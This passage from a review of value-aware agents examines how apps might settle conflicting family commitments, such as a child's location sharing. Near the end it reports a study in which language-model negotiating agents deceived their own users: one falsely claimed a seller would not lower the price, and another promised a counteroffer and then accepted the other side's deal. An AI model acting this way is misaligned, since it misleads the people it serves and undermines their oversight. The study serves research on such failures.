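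Norm type may have predicted choices so well because of what the obligations in this list were for, though this is conjecture. Four of them help children meet and play, three help with picking a child up, and one tells Paul that Mary has reached the park safely. Many people would accept an unwanted message to avoid missing a pick-up. If so, participants chose obligations because of what was at stake in these stories, and norm type carried some of the information that the value profiles were meant to supply. The weights for safety and responsibility shrank when the models included norm type, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. With other stories, such as one about hiding a child's location from a dangerous relative, people might well prefer the prohibitions.

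All the conflicts were imaginary, and adults played the children. Kayal and colleagues defend this by citing research suggesting that simulated tasks produce results comparable to real behaviour. They add that a field study would have required a complete app and long-term use by families to evaluate one part of the system, and that a controlled experiment makes it easier to attribute an effect to its cause. These are reasonable grounds for starting with a simulation, but the research they cite concerns searching for information, which is quite different from imagining what an eight-year-old would want. The researchers also did not use experimental control where it mattered most, since they could have separated recency from screen position by switching the two sides at random.

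## What the work implies for agents that act on people's values

### Whose values count

When Mary reaches the park at 4pm, the Delft method would use her father's values to decide whether her own phone sends her location. In the conflict experiment, every participant played the creditor, the person to whom both commitments were owed. Some played children, but only children making requests, so the person who had to carry out a request never had a value profile.

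Kayal and colleagues chose this design because they thought the creditor's preference was most directly linked to values. Creditors make requests to promote their own values, so the app can compare both requests with a single general profile. To predict what a debtor would prefer, the app might also need to know how the debtor sees the creditor's values and, if the requests come from different people, who has authority over whom.

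That is a sensible start, but an app built on it would give a one-sided picture of the family. Paul's figure for privacy includes Mary's privacy only as he judges it, so the calculation comes out the same even if she minds sharing her location more than he thinks.

Kayal and colleagues expect the relationship between debtor and creditor to be a third important factor, after recency and norm type. In later studies, they want to test whether a value such as respect for authority explains what debtors choose when they have made conflicting commitments to different people. Debtors may also consider their own values and what they believe the creditor's values are.

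These proposals would improve the prediction, but they don't settle who is entitled to decide what the app should do. Suppose Paul asks Mary to tell him when she is at the park, and a friend asks her not to tell her family. A model that has learned that eight-year-olds usually obey their fathers will predict that Mary tells Paul, and it will probably be right. But even an accurate prediction doesn't establish that the app should side with the parent every time. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel's view that the main challenge is to find fair processes for choosing which values to encode. They then set the matter aside and focus on agents that serve one person.

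Negotiation is one candidate for such a process. *Nova* (Aydoğan, Kafalı and colleagues, 2021) describes software agents that bargain over norms for parties with different values. Its co-authors include Catholijn Jonker, who also co-wrote the 2015 proposal for socially adaptive software, and Munindar Singh, who developed the account of commitments that Kayal adapted.

Their test case is a hospital and a government agency that disagree about access to patients' information. The hospital gives more weight to privacy and the agency to national security, and each party's weights sum to 1, as in a general value profile. When an agent receives an offer, it looks for changes that would make the offer better for its own side. It can change whom a norm applies to, its condition, its action or its type, for example by replacing an authorization with a prohibition.

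The agent scores a change by adding the weights of the values that gain and subtracting the weights of those that lose. If the hospital weights privacy at .7 and national security at .3, narrowing access from the whole agency to a single officer scores .4 for the hospital. The same change scores -.4 for an agency with the opposite weights. The agent starts with the offers it scores highest and concedes more as the deadline approaches. It accepts once the other side's offer scores at least as well as the one it was about to make.

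In a sample exchange, the agency asks for unrestricted access and the hospital answers with a ban. The agency then offers to limit access to national security cases, and the hospital narrows it further to one officer, a rule neither side proposed at the start. The Delft app, by contrast, can only choose which of Paul's requests to break. With negotiation, Paul and Mary might agree that she tells another relative when she reaches the park, so somebody knows she is safe and Paul's phone stays quiet. The app's sentence form can express this rule, but the app cannot suggest it.

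The evidence for Nova is thin. Sixteen computer science students, playing the government agency, negotiated with Nova and with a simpler agent that conceded one step at a time regardless of the deadline. Seven students were told to get unrestricted access, while the other nine could settle for access by one officer in a national security case. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the outcome suited both sides, Nova averaged .50 in both groups, compared with .28 and .33 for the simpler agent, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The second group rated its agreements with Nova significantly higher, at 7.8 out of 10 compared with 4.6 for those with the simpler agent.

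The hospital example also leaves patients out of the bargaining, even though the information is about them. Privacy is considered only because the hospital happens to value it. Adding Mary as a party would not be enough, because bargaining is fair only if each side is free to refuse. The Belgian teenagers thought their parents could impose tracking on them, and an eight-year-old is even less able to refuse.

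### Deriving norms from values

Kayal's users write a rule and then say which values it supports. Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2019), in *Deriving Norms from Actions, Values, and Context*, reverse the order. Their software stores how actions affect a user's values and works out the rules from that, so when the user's values or circumstances change, it can update the rules by itself. It does this in five steps:

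1. It stores an activity together with the actions that belong to it. These are either parts of the activity, such as locking a bike when parking it, or alternative ways of doing it, such as taking route A or route B to the doctor.
2. It links each action to values with a number, positive if the action promotes the value and negative if it demotes it.
3. It stores how the context changes those numbers.
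4. It adds up the numbers for each action. A part of an activity becomes obligatory if the total is positive, permitted if it is zero and prohibited if it is negative. Among alternatives, the one with the highest total becomes obligatory and the software prohibits the others. If several tie for the highest total, the user may take any of those.
5. It first does this with no context, then with one contextual factor at a time, then with combinations. It keeps a new rule only if the rule would change what the user does.

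In their example, route A normally promotes safety by 2 because it has less traffic. Late at night this changes by −5, so route A demotes safety by 3. If route B scored 1 at all hours, the software would tell the user to take route A in general and route B late at night. These two rules conflict at night, and the more specific one takes precedence.

An earlier version, *What should I do?* (Tielman, Jonker and van Riemsdijk, 2018), has an example closer to Paul's problem. Someone is getting ready to drive. Finding the car keys is obligatory whatever the person's values, because driving is impossible without them. Taking sunglasses is optional. The person should take them in bright sun, for safety, and leave them when running late, for punctuality. If it is sunny and the person is late, the two rules conflict and neither is more specific, just as with Paul's rules about the park and the meeting.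 The software adds up the numbers for both circumstances and derives a third rule, which here is to take the sunglasses. This rule overrides the others because it has two conditions.

The numbers also contain information that value profiles lose. A negative number can represent harm to Mary's privacy, and a large number can show that an agreement is especially important. Both can change with context, so Mary's first trip to the park alone could matter more than her fiftieth.

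The framework does not represent how important each value is to a particular user. Tielman and colleagues suggest adding this as a set of weights, which a general value profile would provide. The framework also leaves out other people. It can represent sending a text but not who receives it, so it could be used to derive that Mary should share her location without recording that she had promised Paul she would. A family app would have to combine the two approaches.

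Tielman and colleagues acknowledge two strong assumptions. They assume that a single scale can measure effects on different values, so that a gain in safety can cancel a loss of privacy, and that contextual factors are independent, so that the software can add their effects. The second assumption easily fails. An adult's company makes a child much safer in the park after dark but only slightly safer at noon, and a fixed number for "with an adult" cannot represent this difference. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan for the general objection that the combined effect of morally relevant factors is not just the sum of their separate contributions.

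### Where the values come from

Users in the Delft experiment supplied these numbers with pie charts. Kayal and colleagues propose trying to obtain the profiles from behaviour or sensor data instead. Inverse reinforcement learning is a well-known method of this kind in AI research. The software observes what a person does and infers the goals that would explain it.

Chen and colleagues, who include van Riemsdijk, object to inferring people's values from their behaviour, because behaviour shows what people do now, not what they would like to do. This matters a great deal for a program meant to help someone change, since the habits of a person who wants to exercise more would suggest a preference for being inactive. People also act against their own values, and users find it hard to see or correct what such a system infers about them. A company could use the same techniques to steer people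 towards what suits the company.

Family tracking shows how this could go wrong. A parent who checks the map every ten minutes may do so out of anxiety, and some parents in the Mott Poll said tracking made their anxiety worse. Software that treated the checking as a sign of what the parent values would offer more of it.

An agent could also learn from what people in general think. Townsend and colleagues mention Delphi, a 2021 model trained on many people's judgements about everyday situations to predict moral judgements. Such a model could help with a new rule that no other users have rated, which the Delft group profiles don't cover. But it would predict what people commonly find acceptable, which may not be what this family wants.

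Van Riemsdijk's later work mostly favours asking users directly. For example, in *Misalignment in Semantic User Model Elicitation via Conversational Agents*, Berka, Balata and colleagues (2022) study a conversational agent that builds an explicit model of its user to help visually impaired people find their way. They too argue that systems based on behavioural data lack transparency and are hard for users to influence.

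### Deciding or asking

The Delft method is meant to resolve conflicts so that users don't have to. But Kayal and colleagues warn that people may not accept an app that does this, even if its predictions are accurate. The best model in the experiment still mispredicted more than a fifth of the choices, and some mistakes are more serious than others. An unnecessary message would interrupt Paul's meeting, but if the app failed to send a message he needed, he would be left wondering whether his daughter had arrived.

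But asking at the wrong moment defeats the purpose. If the app asks Paul at 4pm whether he wants to hear from Mary, the question disturbs his meeting and reveals that she has arrived. The app would do better to ask as soon as Mary accepts the second request, since testing for a conflict requires only the wording of the two agreements. But Paul would then have to answer questions about conflicts that may never happen.

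Townsend and colleagues also want conflicts settled in advance, but by a wider group of stakeholders, including experts, ethicists and members of the public. Their example is a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses medication. Respect for the user's autonomy favours accepting the refusal, but the duty to prevent harm favours giving the medicine. The stakeholders map the decision step by step, from the robot's reminder to the possible actions and their consequences, and mark where human judgement is needed. Much depends on whether the medicine is critical, like insulin, or more like a vitamin tablet.

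The stakeholders then write rules of the form "when A then B unless C". For example, when the user refuses a non-critical medicine, the robot does not give it, unless the user has refused a set number of times, in which case the robot reports this to a human supervisor. The robot only carries out the stakeholders' choice. To make the rules fair, Townsend and colleagues ask the stakeholders to use John Rawls's veil of ignorance, that is, to choose as if they did not know which person in the situation they would be. This at least makes them consider the person affected, which the Delft model does not require of Paul.

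An "unless" clause would help Paul too, but only if he thought of the meeting in advance. The same is true of the "and" and "or" that Kayal proposed. Townsend and colleagues concede that their method cannot ensure that people have found every exception, only that they can add more later. If outside experts write the rules, they will not know the family, which is the problem that led van Riemsdijk and her co-authors to propose adaptable software.

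*Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* describes a system that picks out dilemmas, presents them to the user and learns from the answers how to settle them. The system therefore asks only about cases where values conflict.

Van Riemsdijk and her colleagues have focused on what happens after the agent gets something wrong. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mismatch: between the agent's support and what the user wants, between the agent's model of the user and the user's own view, and between what the user does and what they would like to do. They propose that the user and the agent talk the problem through. In their example, John tells the agent that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation, but John only wants more variety and asks for swimming. The agent might have drawn the wrong conclusion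 from his behaviour alone.

*Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents* (Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a conversation could find the exact fault. Suppose the agent recommends a run and the user objects because it is raining. The agent may have no information about the rain, or it may have that information but no rule that rain matters. So it first states the goal, the action and the circumstances behind its advice, and the user points to the part that is wrong. If that part follows from facts the agent treats as certain, the agent shows those facts and the user removes the false one. If it was an assumption, the user says what the agent should have assumed instead, and the agent checks why it didn't assume that. If it ranked that option lower, the user can change the ranking. If it lacked a rule, the user can add one.

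Wolff and colleagues have not yet tested the dialogue with users. They also think users should not be able to change everything, since some changes could make the agent unsafe, but they leave open how to protect the parts that should stay fixed. This would be harder in a family, because a parent and a child may disagree about which rules need protecting. Correcting the agent after a mistake works better for advice than for location sharing, because John can ignore a bad suggestion, but Mary cannot take back a location that her father has already seen.

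Questions about values can also be unwelcome. In *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, a Delft dissertation that van Riemsdijk co-supervised, Chen (2026) reports that people in a focus group often felt judged or guilty when an agent probed for their values. Some found explicit mentions of values annoying or passive-aggressive. A larger experiment compared ways of asking people why they had not followed advice. Multiple-choice questions took less effort than open ones but could miss reasons, and people felt that open questions let them answer more completely. These conversations were about failing to keep to health goals, a touchy subject, so a parent setting up an app might react less strongly. Still, the Delft method would ask for a new value profile with every accepted request, and users may tire of that quickly.

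Asking the user also depends on the agent describing the situation honestly. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reports on language-model agents that negotiated on a user's behalf. Substantive input from users raised their payouts, but in 14.3% of the runs the agent misbehaved towards its own user at least once, compared with 8.6% when the user was present but passive. One agent pressed its user to accept a deal by claiming the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. Another told its user it would make a counteroffer and then accepted the other side's proposal.

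These agents were bargaining, not choosing between a user's conflicting rules, so the figures don't measure how often an agent would resolve Paul's conflict as he wishes. They do show that a person can have the final say and still base the decision on false information. Wolff and colleagues' design offers some protection against this, because the agent explains its advice using the same rules and facts that produced it.
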